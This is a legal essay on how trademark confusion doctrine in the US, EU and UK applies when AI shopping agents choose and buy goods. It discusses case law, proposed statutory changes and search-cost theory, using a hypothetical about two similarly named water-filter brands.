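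European courts have also dealt with marks that only a machine processes. In *Google France* (2010), advertisers had bought other companies' trademarks as search keywords. The public never saw the advertisers' keywords, which only caused Google's software to show an advertisement. The Court of Justice held that an advertiser could still infringe, and Bird & Bird cite the case as proof that machine-only uses of a trademark can be unlawful. But the court's test still depended on human understanding, namely whether a reasonably attentive internet user could tell from the advertisement, without difficulty, whose goods it offered.

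Bird & Bird ask whether "reasonably observant" still describes a person who has delegated the looking to a shopping agent, and note that human confusion may arise only when the product is delivered. Piron's *Do we still need brands?* (2026) similarly describes AI as an "intermediary filter" before the purchase, while human perception remains important afterwards. Piron's remedies include clarifying how liability arises, rethinking the legal model of the consumer and ensuring that trademarks remain visible. The last of these would most strengthen the view that the user is the consumer. If the agent had to show the brand name and a photograph before payment, a court could again ask what a reasonable person would have noticed at that point.

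A more serious problem is that an observant user can weaken the trademark owner's claim. Suppose the user opens the parcel, sees "Tarnwich" and realises at once that the agent bought the wrong brand. The user was never mistaken about who made the filters. Yet Tarnwick has lost a $30 sale, and the user may keep the $18 filters to avoid returning them. If only the user's own confusion counts, the transaction adds little to Tarnwick's case unless the user overlooks the error, even though the lost sale is the same either way.

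### Writing machines into the statute

Pane would address that problem by amending the Lanham Act. The main amendment would define "consumer" as "any individual or entity, human or machine," that takes in commercial information and acts on it when making a purchase. Another, adapted from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, would define a machine as technology that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions.

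The best argument for legislation is that trademark owners, not shoppers, bring these cases. Pane quotes the US Supreme Court's statement in *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014) that, although consumers benefit from enforcement, "the cause of action is for competitors, not consumers". *POM Wonderful* concerned false advertising, but the same reasoning applies to trademarks. If a rival takes a sale by misusing a mark, the owner suffers the same loss whether the misuse worked on a person or on software. And if legislators want courts to count both, an express rule would give sellers clearer warning than a judge stretching the word "confusion".

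Pane would also widen the definition of "use in commerce" so that a mark counts as used on goods when it is visible on the package or when someone integrates it into a digital interface. The proposal responds to decisions such as *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU.com* (2005), in which the court compared a company's internal use of a mark to a person's private thoughts. The change could matter for shopping agents because a product feed may contain a brand name that no shopper sees.

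The proposed definition of "consumer" would have no direct effect on section 32(1) or section 43(a)(1)(A), because neither contains the word. It might influence judges, who often use the word in their own tests, but that is an indirect way to amend a statute. The definition is also very broad, and arguably covers price-comparison crawlers and retailers' stock-ordering systems as well as shopping agents.

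The proposed change to section 43(a) rests on a more basic mistake. According to Pane, the section now creates liability for conduct likely to deceive "another person", and adding "or machine" would extend it to conduct that deceives an agent. But "another person" in the section means the business falsely linked to the goods, not whoever is deceived. The U.S. Code text concerns confusion about the affiliation "of such person with another person", or about the origin, sponsorship or approval of goods "by another person". If Tarnwich's maker is the defendant, "such person" is Tarnwich's maker and "another person" is Tarnwick's maker. The text doesn't mention the shopper. This reading fits the Supreme Court's name for this kind of claim, "false association", which the law firm BFKN quotes from *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014).

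Pane's wording would make the section prohibit false suggestions that a machine had approved the goods. A seller who printed "Recommended by ChatGPT" on a box without any basis might then infringe. That could be a sensible rule, but it would not help Tarnwick. The draft also adds "or machine" to the opening words, "Any person", which would make the software a possible defendant. But software has no assets to pay damages, and a court has already treated an AI assistant as a tool, not a person.

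These faults are only in the wording. Congress could achieve what Pane wants by adding words such as "any person, or any software buying on a person's behalf" after "to deceive" in section 43(a). It would need to make the same change in section 32, which the proposal leaves unchanged. Courts would then have to decide what counts as deceiving software. Pane acknowledges that they have not yet decided how to measure an AI intermediary's impressions.

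### Agents as a second audience

De Amstalden and Schafer agree that agents matter to trademark law but think existing rules can handle most of the changes ahead. They start from the usual justification for trademarks, that brands save people effort. An agent that could compare every product on its merits would not need that help, and buyers have never had a duty to consider trademarks. They conclude that much of what worries brand owners is obsolescence rather than infringement, and that trademark law should not protect brand owners from becoming obsolete.

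That perfect shopper may never exist, however. Real agents have weaknesses of their own, and so de Amstalden and Schafer suggest treating them, or rather their developers, as a second audience for trademark law alongside people. What follows from an agent's error would depend on who controls the agent and why it went wrong:

- An independent agent simply fails to tell two brands apart. This gives the trademark owner no claim against the agent provider, although the user may have one.
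- A retailer runs the agent and profits when it steers users towards the retailer's own stock. Trademark law is the right tool here, as it was in the Lush case against Amazon.
- A competitor floods the web with false data so that agents treat two brands as interchangeable. Competition law, or in some cases the criminal law on hacking, is a better fit.
- A competitor alters its logo so that only software misreads it, as in their example of Kunz beans that a robot takes for Hinz. Here trademark law should protect Hinz.

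The argument about honest failures relies on a World Trade Organization ruling on Australia's plain packaging for tobacco. The panel held that Article 16.1 lets owners act against infringing uses but doesn't oblige governments to preserve the market conditions that keep a mark distinctive. By the same reasoning, a government would not have to restrict shopping agents merely because they make brands less distinct from one another.

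The altered logo is hard to deal with under existing law because no person would find the Kunz label similar to the Hinz mark. A court could interpret "similar" in Article 16.1 to include "similar from the perspective of an AISA" (an autonomous shopping agent), but de Amstalden and Schafer think an explicit change in the law would be more transparent. They expect existing law to cover most problems, but both they and Pane favour new wording for cases in which only software is misled.

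If agents count as an audience, a court must decide how capable an agent to imagine. De Amstalden and Schafer propose an "average AI", modelled on the average consumer and based on international benchmarks, with each country choosing the score it requires. This agent need not have a perfect memory, because real agents also take shortcuts. They admit that agents improve quickly and differ widely. In ScamWorld, for example, the worst of six models from the same year fell for about three times as many scams as the best. A trademark can last for decades, but a model may be out of date within months. A court could reduce this problem by testing the agents that shoppers were using when the defendant sold the goods, but a trademark office deciding on a new registration has no comparable date to use.

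Honest competitors would also be harmed if "similar" included whatever a popular agent can't distinguish. Tarnwick's maker could object to names that no shopper would mix up with its own, and a small company might lose its brand because of a fault in somebody else's software. De Amstalden and Schafer suggest asking whether a mark is "intentionally designed to mislead a digital shopping assistant". A rule limited to such cases would avoid most of the harm.

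### How the law treats human intermediaries

People have long bought goods through others. De Amstalden and Schafer compare the first shopping programs to the servants whom wealthy families sent on errands in the nineteenth century. Curtis and Platts note that before the Piggly Wiggly store in Memphis introduced self-service in 1916, shoppers asked an assistant, who suggested a product and took it from behind the counter. Courts have therefore had many chances to decide whose perception matters when one person wants the goods and another selects them.

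#### Grocers, doctors and pharmacists in Europe

The leading European ruling is the European Court of Justice's *Björnekulla Fruktindustrier v Procordia Food* (2004). Procordia owned the trademark Bostongurka for chopped pickled gherkins. Its competitor Björnekulla wanted the mark revoked, arguing that it had become the ordinary name for the product, and produced two consumer surveys. Procordia answered with a survey of leading businesses in groceries, mass catering and food stalls. The Swedish courts needed to know whether the views of consumers or of these businesses counted.

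The European Court of Justice held that the perception of consumers and end users generally plays the decisive role, because the aim of the trade is to get them to buy the product. Depending on the market, a court must also consider how far intermediaries influence what people buy, and therefore how intermediaries perceive the mark. The judges described the intermediary's role as detecting and anticipating demand as well as increasing or directing it, a description that would also fit a shopping agent quite well.

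The case concerned a mark that had allegedly become generic, not confusion between two marks, and the intermediaries were people in the food trade, so it only indirectly supports the view that software's confusion should count. Still, the court included intermediaries because they influence purchases, and an agent that chooses the product has more influence than a wholesaler. It remains to be shown that such an agent also perceives marks, which the court could take for granted with a grocer.

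A ruling on prescription medicines is more relevant because it concerned confusion. The European Court of Justice's judgment of 26 April 2007, known as *Alcon* or *Travatan*, arose when Alcon applied to register Travatan for eye medicines and the owner of an earlier Italian mark, Trivastan, objected. Alcon's products required a prescription, so patients could not pick them from a shelf. The lower court had defined the relevant public as patients, doctors and pharmacists. The Court of Justice dismissed Alcon's appeal, holding that professionals' influence over the choice, even when it is decisive, does not in itself rule out confusion among patients.

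This weakens the argument that there can be no confusion when no human chooses the product. A patient taking a prescribed drug has about as little say in the brand as a user whose agent orders the filters, yet the patient's confusion still counts. The court reasoned that patients are likely to come across both products, even if in separate purchases at different times. The trademark blog The IPKat (2007) found this reasoning "rather puzzling", and not everyone has followed it. In one decision on an antibiotic, the Intellectual Property Office of Ireland treated the average doctor or pharmacist as the "consumer" and found that their professional care made confusion less likely.

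If patients and professionals both count, one group may be confused when the other is not. Managing IP's *Split understanding on the relevant public* describes a national supreme court that relied on *Alcon* to hold that confusion within one group is enough. If that rule applied to shopping agents as a group of their own, their mistakes alone could establish infringement, even where every user noticed the difference. But doctors and pharmacists are members of the public, and a court would have to depart from the ordinary meaning of "public" to include software.

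#### Professional buyers and bystanders in the United States

American courts consider whether the individual who makes the buying decision is likely to be confused. In *Astra v. Beckman* (1983), one company sold drugs to hospitals and another sold them blood analysers, both under the name Astra. The federal appeals court in Boston considered the people who chose each product rather than the hospital as a whole. They were different specialists with little reason to confuse the two suppliers. In *Electronic Design*, the Federal Circuit likewise gave great weight to the expertise of corporate buyers.

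These cases can support either side. Someone who thinks an AI agent's confusion should count would note that the courts passed over the institution that paid and examined whoever made the choice. An opponent would answer that the courts were looking for a human being in each case, and would just as readily pass over the agent and examine its user.

US courts also count confusion among some people who never buy the product. In *Ferrari v. Roberts* (1991), which involved kits that made ordinary cars look like Ferraris, the appeals court found infringement because of post-sale confusion among onlookers, relying partly on the deletion of "purchasers" from the statute. In *Arrowpoint Capital v. Arrowpoint Asset Management* (2015), an appeals court in Philadelphia held that a trial judge was wrong to focus on confusion among actual customers. In financial services, mistakes by brokers and others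 in the trade could matter too.

Trademark law protects against confusion that causes commercial harm, so some mistakes do not count. In *Lang v. Retirement Living* (1991), a small publisher received hundreds of telephone calls meant for a magazine with a similar name. The appeals court in New York held that this was not relevant confusion, because the callers' mistake was not the kind that could affect the publisher's sales.

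The callers in *Lang* were people with false beliefs, but the publisher lost no sales through their confusion. A shopping agent that buys Tarnwich instead of Tarnwick may hold no belief at all, yet Tarnwick loses a sale every time. If only commercial harm mattered, the agent's mistake would deserve more attention than the callers' confusion.

#### The servant and the agent

Suppose a user sends a human assistant to buy Tarnwick filters, and the assistant comes back with Tarnwich because the labels look alike. A court would not dismiss the assistant's mistake just because the user never saw the label. If the label misleads an AI agent instead, the rival gains the same sale. This is probably the best argument for counting AI agents' mistakes as confusion, and it doesn't depend on whether software can hold beliefs.

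There is one good reason to treat human assistants and AI agents differently. Courts ask whether a mark is likely to confuse a class of buyers, not whether a particular buyer made a mistake. A human assistant's error is evidence about that class because other people have similar eyes and memories, whereas an agent's error is mainly evidence about one model, and perhaps only one version of it.

The same point makes the dispute over whose confusion counts less important. Tarnwick's maker would be suing over the Tarnwich name, not over a single parcel. If the Tarnwich filters are also sold to ordinary shoppers, the maker can try to prove that the name is likely to confuse those shoppers, without relying on the agent's mistake. Whose confusion counts decides the case only when software makes a mistake that people would not make, or when a product reaches its buyers almost entirely through agents.

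Existing law can cover even some mistakes that only a machine would make. A seller who types "Tarnwick" into the brand field of a Tarnwich listing is using the identical mark for identical goods. TRIPS presumes a likelihood of confusion in that case, and EU law doesn't require separate proof of it. The owner would still have to show that the hidden field was a use of the mark in trade and, in Europe, that it harmed one of the mark's functions, such as indicating origin. Courts judge that harm partly from a person's point of view, so the human buyer still matters. But this case is far easier than that of the altered Kunz logo, where Hinz would need either a judge who reads existing law generously or a new statute.

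## Applying the confusion test to an agent's purchase

A court that treats the user as the consumer must still decide what the user was likely to believe about a listing, even when only software read it. The nearest precedents concern people who searched Amazon for a brand it didn't stock and saw rival products instead. On similar facts, an English court ruled mostly against Amazon in 2014 and an American court ruled for it in 2015.

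### Lush v Amazon

Lush kept its soaps and bath bombs off Amazon, partly to protect its reputation as an ethical brand. It sued Amazon over three practices. The first two involved advertisements that Amazon paid Google to show to people who searched for "lush". Some included the name, in phrases such as "Low Prices on Lush Soap", and others mentioned only bath bombs or similar goods. The third was on Amazon's own site, where a shopper who typed "lu" saw suggestions such as "lush bath bombs", which led to a page of similar products from other companies.

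The judge, John Baldwin, held that the advertisements naming Lush infringed its trademark, because people would not expect Amazon to advertise Lush soap unless it had some to sell. The advertisements without the name did not infringe. According to the Law Gazette's *Cosmetic Warriors Ltd and another v Amazon.co.uk Ltd and another*, Baldwin thought an average consumer would recognise them as coming from another supplier of similar products.

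Amazon's own site also infringed. The menu gave shoppers reason to think that a click would take them to Lush bath bombs. The next page offered other companies' products "without any overt reference to the Lush item not being available" (quoted in World IP Review's *Lush defeats Amazon in trademark battle*). Baldwin applied the test from *Google France* and found that the average consumer could not tell without difficulty that these were not Lush products. De Amstalden and Schafer point out that other retailers, such as Debenhams, told shoppers when a search found nothing. In the court's view, this led shoppers to expect the same from Amazon, so its silence was more misleading than if every shop had stayed silent.

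About six weeks later the parties returned to court over the terms of the order. Amazon wanted express permission to keep answering searches for Lush with other brands, and Baldwin refused. In the High Court's *Cosmetic Warriors Ltd & Anor v Amazon.co.uk Ltd & Anor* (2014), he reasoned that Amazon uses the Lush mark whenever it answers a customer's search for "Lush" with alternatives. Whether that use infringes depends on the page the customer then sees. Neither side had argued the point, so this reasoning carries less weight than the main judgment, but it closely fits shopping agents. When an agent searches a shop for "Tarnwick" and the shop returns Tarnwich, the shop has arguably used the Tarnwick mark even if its reply never includes the word.

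Amazon also complained that its software made infringement hard to avoid. Baldwin called this "a fairly weak point", since Amazon could have told customers that the goods were not Lush.

### Multi Time Machine v. Amazon

Multi Time Machine (MTM) made military-style watches priced at several hundred dollars and kept them off Amazon to preserve an exclusive image. A shopper who searched Amazon for "mtm special ops" saw that phrase three times at the top of the page, followed by ten results. None was an MTM product, and most were watches by makers such as Luminox and Chase-Durer, each with a photograph and the maker's name in large bold letters. One was a novel called *The Moses Expedition*. As in the Lush case, Amazon didn't say that it had no products from the brand the shopper wanted.

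The district court gave judgment for Amazon without a trial, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon.com* (2015), although De Amstalden and Schafer write that it sided with MTM. In July 2015 the Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment, with Judge Silverman dissenting. Managing IP's *US Ninth Circuit revives initial interest confusion in Amazon trade mark case* covered the decision as a comeback for the doctrine. In October the same three judges withdrew their opinion and ruled for Amazon by two votes to one, with Silverman writing for the majority.

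The majority asked only who the reasonable consumer was and what that person would believe from what was on the screen. It assumed someone used to shopping online and careful about buying an expensive watch, who would read the names and know that these were other brands. Silverman compared the page to a diner where a customer asks for a Coke and hears "No Coke. Pepsi."

Judge Bea dissented because he thought a jury should decide. He reasoned that a shopper might look at a Luminox watch because they supposed that Luminox had bought MTM or that MTM made parts for Luminox watches. He also noted that other online shops, Overstock and Buy.com, told people who searched for MTM that there were no results. The English court had used the same kind of comparison against Amazon, but the American majority saw no need for an explicit notice when the labels were clear.

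Part of the difference comes from the legal tests. The English court asked whether shoppers could identify the source without difficulty, so any doubt that Amazon's menu created counted against the company. In the American case, MTM had to prove that confusion was probable. The judges also looked at different parts of the shopper's visit. Baldwin paid close attention to the suggestions that led people to the results, whereas the American majority thought the product labels decided the question, however the shopper had reached them.

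De Amstalden and Schafer argue that shopping agents weaken both rulings. The reasoning in *MTM* assumes that the shopper sees a name and photograph before buying, which may not happen when an agent buys. The *Lush* ruling relied partly on Amazon's control of a search tool that served its own sales, and they expected that independent companies with less to gain would run most future agents. Their point about *Lush* has held up less well than their point about *MTM*, because Amazon now has its own shopping assistant and a court could still face a company that both interprets the request and profits from the answer.

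### Uses of a mark that shoppers never see

Much of what an agent reads is invisible to its user. American courts have dealt with hidden uses of trademarks since the 1990s, when some businesses put competitors' names in their metatags, which are descriptions in a page's code that early search engines used to rank results. *Brookfield*, the case with the motorway billboard, held that this could infringe. In *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009), the appeals court in New York held that Google used a trademark by displaying it to advertisers and selling it to them as a keyword. *Network Automation* then held that an advertiser who buys the keyword also uses the trademark.

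Treating the purchase of a keyword as a use of the trademark has not helped trademark owners much, because they still have to prove confusion. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lerner & Rowe PC v. Brown Engstrand & Shely LLC* (2024), the owner lost without a trial. A rival law firm had bought its name as a Google keyword but never included the name in its advertisements. The court compared the marks people saw on the page, not the words Google's software used to produce the page, and "Lerner & Rowe" looks nothing like the rival's name, "Accident Law Group".

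Judge Desai agreed with the result but doubted that buying a keyword should count as using the mark. The advertiser only bids on the word, whereas a business that writes a rival's name into its metatags attaches the mark to its own site. Hartzler explains in an article for the law firm Katten that the Lanham Act would not apply to keyword bidding if Desai's view prevailed. Two weeks earlier, the appeals court in New York had ruled in another keyword case, *1-800 Contacts v. JAND*. In *Ninth Circuit Tells Trademark Owners to Stop Suing Over Competitive Keyword Ads*, Goldman reads the two decisions together as a warning to trademark owners to give up such claims.

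A false entry in a product feed is closer to a metatag than to a keyword. A seller who types "Tarnwick" into the brand field of a Tarnwich listing attaches the mark to its own product, so the entry might count as a use even under Desai's narrower view. Confusion is easiest to prove if the agent repeats the entry to the user, for example as "Tarnwick filters, $18", because a person then sees the Tarnwick name on another company's goods. If the agent reads the field and buys without showing the user the name, the mark's owner can point only to the agent's mistake, unless the purchase misleads someone later.

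### The factors applied to Tarnwick

The judges in *MTM* thought the eight *Sleekcraft* factors suited their case poorly. Courts developed that test for brands with similar names, and nobody claimed "Luminox" resembled "MTM". The test suits the Tarnwich filters much better, because the possible confusion comes from their name.

Suppose Tarnwick's maker sues Tarnwich's maker in California. One online shop stocks both filters, and users have asked their agents for Tarnwick by name. IPWatchdog argues that the confusion test is losing "the consumer it was built around". That is fairly accurate for some of the test's factors, but others hardly change when an agent does the buying.

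Relatedness of the goods applies as usual, because the two companies sell the same kind of filter whoever places the order. The likelihood of either company expanding into the other's market doesn't matter, since they already compete. Sales channels matter little, because the Ninth Circuit doesn't consider it informative that two companies both sell online.

The strength of the Tarnwick mark also still matters when a shopper delegates the purchase to an agent. Distinctive names get wide protection partly because a person who searches for one probably wants that particular product, and the same is true of someone who types the name to an agent. But a strong mark can't make up for otherwise weak evidence of confusion. The majority in *MTM* would have ruled the same way for a brand as famous as Apple, given the clear labels.

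Intent becomes more complicated when an agent makes the purchase. If Tarnwich's maker chose its name to catch hurried shoppers, courts will presume as usual that the name deceives shoppers. If the evidence shows only a plan to mislead software, such as false entries in a product feed, the presumption is weaker, because the plan could succeed without deceiving people. A company that learns that agents keep sending it Tarnwick's customers and does nothing also gives a court some reason to infer that it welcomed the mistakes.

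The remaining three factors depend heavily on what the user saw and did:

| Factor | Agent recommends | Agent proposes an order | Agent buys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the marks | The user compares listings, usually with photographs | The user sees an order summary, perhaps only a name and price | The user first sees the name on the box |
| Buyer's care | Attention paid to the options | Attention paid to the summary | Precision of the instruction |
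| Actual confusion | Mistaken choices | Mistaken approvals | Purchase records and complaints after delivery |

#### Similarity

An agent can change how buyers see or hear the two marks. On a shop's page, different packaging and colours might help buyers tell the two filters apart despite their similar names. An order summary may show only the names, which differ by one letter. The Tarnwich name could therefore be more confusing on a confirmation screen than on a shelf, even though its maker hasn't changed anything. If the agent reads its suggestions aloud, the user has to compare the names mostly by sound and can't check the spelling.

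When an agent buys without the user's involvement, no person sees either mark before the sale. *Lerner & Rowe* suggests that, unless a court treated the agent itself as the consumer, it would disregard the text the agent processed, just as the court in that case disregarded the text Google's software processed. The later court would then compare the mark on the box the user receives with the name the user remembers.

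#### The buyer's care

People usually take little care over an $18 filter, which favours Tarnwick. But the Ninth Circuit regards online shoppers as increasingly experienced, and in *Lerner & Rowe* it thought people who typed the exact trademark would be especially discerning. *Confusion Mélange*, a 2023 student article by Walsh, contrasts this approach with a decision in Utah that treated internet shoppers as easily swayed, and with the Eighth Circuit's view that a jury should decide how sophisticated buyers are.

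The Ninth Circuit's reasoning fits an agent that only recommends products, because the user still reads the results, but it fits the other arrangements badly. The judges assumed that people who know Google's layout will scroll past the advertisements to the result they want, and a user who delegates the search doesn't scroll. A user who types "Tarnwick" cares about the brand but may not check which brand the agent found. If anything, the precise instruction gives the user more reason to trust the result.

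A court could instead ask how carefully agents shop. Price would be a poor guide to their care, because an agent can read an $18 listing as thoroughly as a $500 one. An agent's care depends more on its design and instructions. In ScamWorld, for example, adding a one-sentence warning to the request made agents much harder to deceive. Judges can estimate from experience how closely people read a filter box, but they would need expert evidence to estimate how closely an agent reads a listing.

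#### Actual confusion

Trademark owners can usually describe a few confused customers but don't know what share of customers were confused. *Lerner & Rowe* was unusual because the court could estimate that share. Google had shown the rival firm's advertisement 109,322 times, and 236 callers had mentioned Lerner & Rowe when the rival asked how they had found its number. The court counted all 236 as confused, although some plainly were not, and still got a rate of only 0.216%, which it treated as direct evidence that confusion was unlikely.

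Agents could make such figures common, since agent providers can record both the instruction and the purchase, but deciding what to count is difficult. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 instructions to buy Tarnwick filters, 500 end in a purchase of Tarnwich. In 300 of those cases, the agent distinguishes the two brands and tells the user that it is buying a substitute. In the other 200, the agent mistakes Tarnwich for Tarnwick and reports that it has bought what the user wanted. Of those 200 users, 150 notice the name when the parcels arrive.

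The 5% confusion rate that Tarnwick's maker would like to claim includes users who knew they were getting another brand. When they paid, 200 users (2%) were mistaken about whose filters they were buying. After delivery, only 50 (0.5%) still were. All three figures would be weak evidence of confusion in the Ninth Circuit, which has quoted a leading treatise's view that survey results below 10% can be evidence against confusion. An owner might do better with a survey that isolates the people most exposed to the similar name.

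The survey would need a different design for each kind of agent. For an agent that recommends products, researchers could show people the suggestions and ask who makes each filter. For one that proposes orders, they could show the confirmation screen. For one that buys on its own, they would have to hand people a box, and the survey would measure what people infer from the box rather than what led to the purchase.

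Purchase records also don't reveal beliefs. In *MTM*, Amazon showed that people who searched for "Luminox" were 21 times as likely to buy a Luminox watch as people who searched for "MTM Special Ops". Amazon took this as evidence that nobody was confused, but Bea thought a jury might disagree, since confused shoppers could have gone away to think about it. An agent's log shows exactly which filter the agent bought, but not what the user thought it was.

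### Can labels that only the agent read cure confusion?

Suppose the Tarnwich listing gives the maker's name in bold beside a clear photograph. The agent reads all of it and places an order. The user sees only a message that the water filters will arrive on Thursday. The listing would probably have satisfied the majority in *MTM* if the user had seen it.

Tarnwich's maker could argue that the user should count as having read whatever the agent read, but this argument should fail unless the court treats the agent as the consumer. The law of agency often treats an employer as knowing what an employee learned at work, but that rule determines who bears the consequences when one person fails to pass information to another. Trademark confusion depends on what buyers are likely to believe, and a label can't correct the belief of someone who never received its contents.

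A better defence is that the Tarnwich name did not cause the mistake. If the agent read "Tarnwich" correctly but carelessly told the user that it had bought Tarnwick, the error was in the agent's report. If the agent took "Tarnwich" for a spelling of "Tarnwick", the similar name contributed to the user's false belief, and Tarnwick's owner can trace that belief back to the name through the agent. A trademark claim against Tarnwich's maker therefore depends on why the agent made the mistake, even when the user receives the same message and parcel in both cases.

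An agent could prevent most of this by passing the information on to the user. In Silverman's diner, the waiter prevents confusion by telling the customer about the Pepsi, and telling only the cook would not help. A message such as "The shop has no Tarnwick filters, but Tarnwich makes a similar one for $18" would give the user the explanation that Lush's customers never got.

The details of a confirmation screen could matter a great deal. In *Lerner & Rowe*, some advertisements identified the law firm that placed them only by a web address in small, pale type. The court accepted that these might confuse people in isolation, but the same page also showed a result for Lerner & Rowe itself. A confirmation screen usually shows one product, so the user has no Tarnwick filter to compare it with, and a small "Tarnwich" helps much less than it would on a page of search results.

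### When no person saw the results

Initial interest confusion, which clears up before the sale, can easily arise when an agent proposes an order. The user glances at the screen, mistakes the filters for Tarnwick's, and then notices the different spelling. But the order is ready and the filters cost $12 less, so the user approves it. That user is much like the drivers in *Brookfield* who stayed at the wrong video shop because it was convenient.

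An agent buying alone might go through a similar sequence. It picks the Tarnwich listing as a match, identifies the product as another brand from its product code, and buys it anyway because it is cheaper. The rival gains a sale from the similar name, which is the harm the doctrine addresses. But the Ninth Circuit requires "likely confusion, not mere diversion", and here no person was confused at any stage. The owner could succeed only if the court counted the agent's brief error as a customer's.

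A trademark owner can have trouble with this doctrine even when a human being was confused. Walsh reports that federal courts in New York have also expected proof of intentional deception in internet cases. Tarnwick's maker could not supply that proof if its rival had arrived at the name by chance. In England, the Court of Appeal has rejected the doctrine for search advertising.

The owner doesn't need this doctrine when the agent wrongly reports that it has bought Tarnwick and the user believes it. The user is mistaken at the time of payment, so the timing is the same as in ordinary point-of-sale confusion. The case is unusual only because the mistaken belief came from the agent's message rather than the product, which makes the cause harder to prove.

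### Confusion on delivery

When an agent buys alone, the user may first see the Tarnwich name, and be misled by it, when the parcel arrives. Bird & Bird suggest that a British trademark owner could rely on *Iconix* in such a case. Iconix, which owns the sportswear brand Umbro, sued Dream Pairs for selling shoes through Amazon and eBay with a logo somewhat similar to Umbro's diamond. According to CMS's *Supreme Court delivers key ruling on post-sale confusion in trade mark infringement*, the trial judge found that the Amazon listings and product labelling made clear that Dream Pairs was a separate brand. Iconix therefore needed to show that people could be confused later, when they saw the shoes on someone's feet.

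In *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL v Dream Pairs Europe Inc and another* (2025), the UK Supreme Court restored a trial judge's dismissal of a trademark claim. The trial judge had found only a faint resemblance between the logos. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the logos looked much more alike to a person standing nearby and looking down at a boot. But the trial judge had considered the viewing angles and reached a reasonable conclusion, so the Court of Appeal had no good ground for substituting its own.

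Dream Pairs won the case, although the Supreme Court rejected its main legal arguments. It had argued that courts should judge similarity by comparing the logos side by side, and that confusion after a sale should count only if it affected another purchase. The Court held that courts may consider how people realistically see a product after the sale, and that confusion at that stage can establish infringement even if it never affects a purchase. The average consumer need not be someone who bought the product.

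These rulings help Tarnwick's maker. A British court could ask how the name looks to someone opening a parcel at home, with no Tarnwick box nearby for comparison. The maker would not have to show that the user later bought the wrong filters again. But unlike someone who glimpses a moving boot, the user holds the box, can read it in good light, and knows which brand to expect. Many users would notice the difference, and they would not be confused about who made the filters, even if they were annoyed with the agent.

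The filters may also confuse people who never handled the box, such as guests who see a cartridge in the kitchen. The user could be misled for months if the agent's order history says "Tarnwick". If the water tastes bad, the user may stop buying Tarnwick's filters and warn friends about them, which would harm the brand more than one lost sale.

American law allows a similar claim. Neither of the Lanham Act's main infringement provisions mentions the point of sale, as Bea stressed in *MTM*. The American cases about onlookers often involved goods that owners display, such as the copied clock in *Mastercrafters* and the imitation Ferraris. Few people buy a water filter to impress others, so the argument about onlookers would help Tarnwick's maker little. But the user who opens the parcel is the customer, and customers' confusion counts even on the cautious reading of the 1962 amendment.

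Trademark owners would have trouble proving confusion in both countries. Users who notice the wrong name on the box are likely to complain, but their complaints show that seeing the box corrected their mistake. Users who never notice would be the owner's best evidence, but they have no reason to contact anyone.

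## How much weight agents give to brand names

The user in the Tarnwick example asked for a brand, but many people will ask for a good water filter and let the agent choose. Tarnwick's reputation then helps its maker only if the agent gives some weight to a familiar name. Whether agents do this also matters for the law, because the usual argument for protecting trademarks is that buyers rely on them to avoid checking every product.

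### Trademarks as a shortcut

Dogan and Lemley (2007) write in *A Search-Costs Theory of Limiting Doctrines in Trademark Law* that trademarks "have value because they reduce consumer search costs". Search costs are the time and effort it takes to find out what a product is like. A familiar name saves that effort only if no other company may use it. In *Qualitex v. Jacobson* (1995), the US Supreme Court likewise wrote that trademark law reduces "the customer's costs of shopping and making purchasing decisions". Exclusive use of a name also gives sellers a reason to maintain quality, because disappointed customers know which name to avoid.

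On this theory, a familiar name can support a price premium of up to what it would cost the buyer to check the alternative. Suppose Tarnwick's filter costs $30 and an equally good but unfamiliar one costs $18. A buyer who doesn't know that they are equally good has to check, which makes sense only if checking costs less than the $12 it would save. If checking means reading reviews for an hour, paying extra for Tarnwick may be the sensible choice. An agent can read the same reviews for a few cents, so the premium should shrink accordingly.

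Landes and Posner (1987), in *Trademark Law*, formalized the economics of trademarks and used it to explain the law at the time. Dogan and Lemley use the same theory to argue for limits on trademark rights. The theory justifies less protection for a mark that saves buyers less effort.

Some scholars doubted the search-cost theory of trademarks long before shopping agents arrived. *A Consumer Decision-Making Theory of Trademark Law* argues that search costs often don't affect how people behave, and that people don't always want them reduced. Sheff, in *Biasing Brands*, compares the theory's assumption that shoppers are analytical with research in marketing and consumer psychology. A heavily advertised name comes to mind first, which can keep people loyal to a market leader even when a rival offers better value. Tylenol, for example, sells better than its price would justify, since generic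 acetaminophen contains the same drug and costs less.

### An AI that needs no shortcut

In *AI and the "Death of Trademark"*, Grynberg (2019) describes a thought experiment in which an AI knows its owner's tastes better than the owner does and handles all the shopping. People use trademarks as a shortcut because their time and attention are limited, and they miss some better products as a result. Grynberg therefore calls this shortcut a "second-best solution". The imagined AI has no such limits and can judge each product directly.

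One of Grynberg's examples is *Maker's Mark v. Diageo* (2012), in which a bourbon maker successfully sued a tequila producer over a similar red wax seal. The court thought drinkers might assume the two companies were connected. Few shoppers in a liquor store would check, but an AI agent could do so immediately. It might not even need to, because reviews of a tequila are better evidence of its quality than a link with a good bourbon.

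Much of trademark law would then serve little purpose. Grynberg thinks a small core might survive to ensure that people receive what their AIs order, and for that purpose a code such as ZL3XC!7K4BV would work as well as "Apple". False advertising law could become more important because it applies to a message as a whole, and a seller would have to fake much more than a name to fool the AI. But Grynberg adds in a footnote that a less advanced AI might give too much weight to trademarks and too little to better evidence. That warning may fit today's agents better than the main argument does.

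Farley (2023) makes a similar argument about today's markets in *Trademarks in an Algorithmic World*. Digital tools give online shoppers product information more efficiently than trademarks do, so search costs no longer explain what trademarks are for. A mark can even misinform buyers by hiding who makes the product. Farley concludes that courts now protect brands as property without a good reason and should ask in each case whether protection is justified.

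Farley's companion chapter, *Do Trademarks Reduce Search Costs in the Age of Information* (2023), adds that a trademark is just a string of zeros and ones to a computer, and that any other unique string could replace it. That is true of a database but not of a language model, which was trained on thousands of pages about some brands and none about others. Even an arbitrary code would need legal protection, because sellers can copy it as easily as a name.

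### The case for keeping brands visible

Sevastianova (2023) replies that trademarks save effort but also show people that alternatives exist, and that choosing among alternatives has value in itself. An agent that uses past purchases to predict what its user wants may keep buying the same crisps after the user has decided to eat better. Even if the agent always chose well, people who never choose for themselves would get less practice at making decisions.

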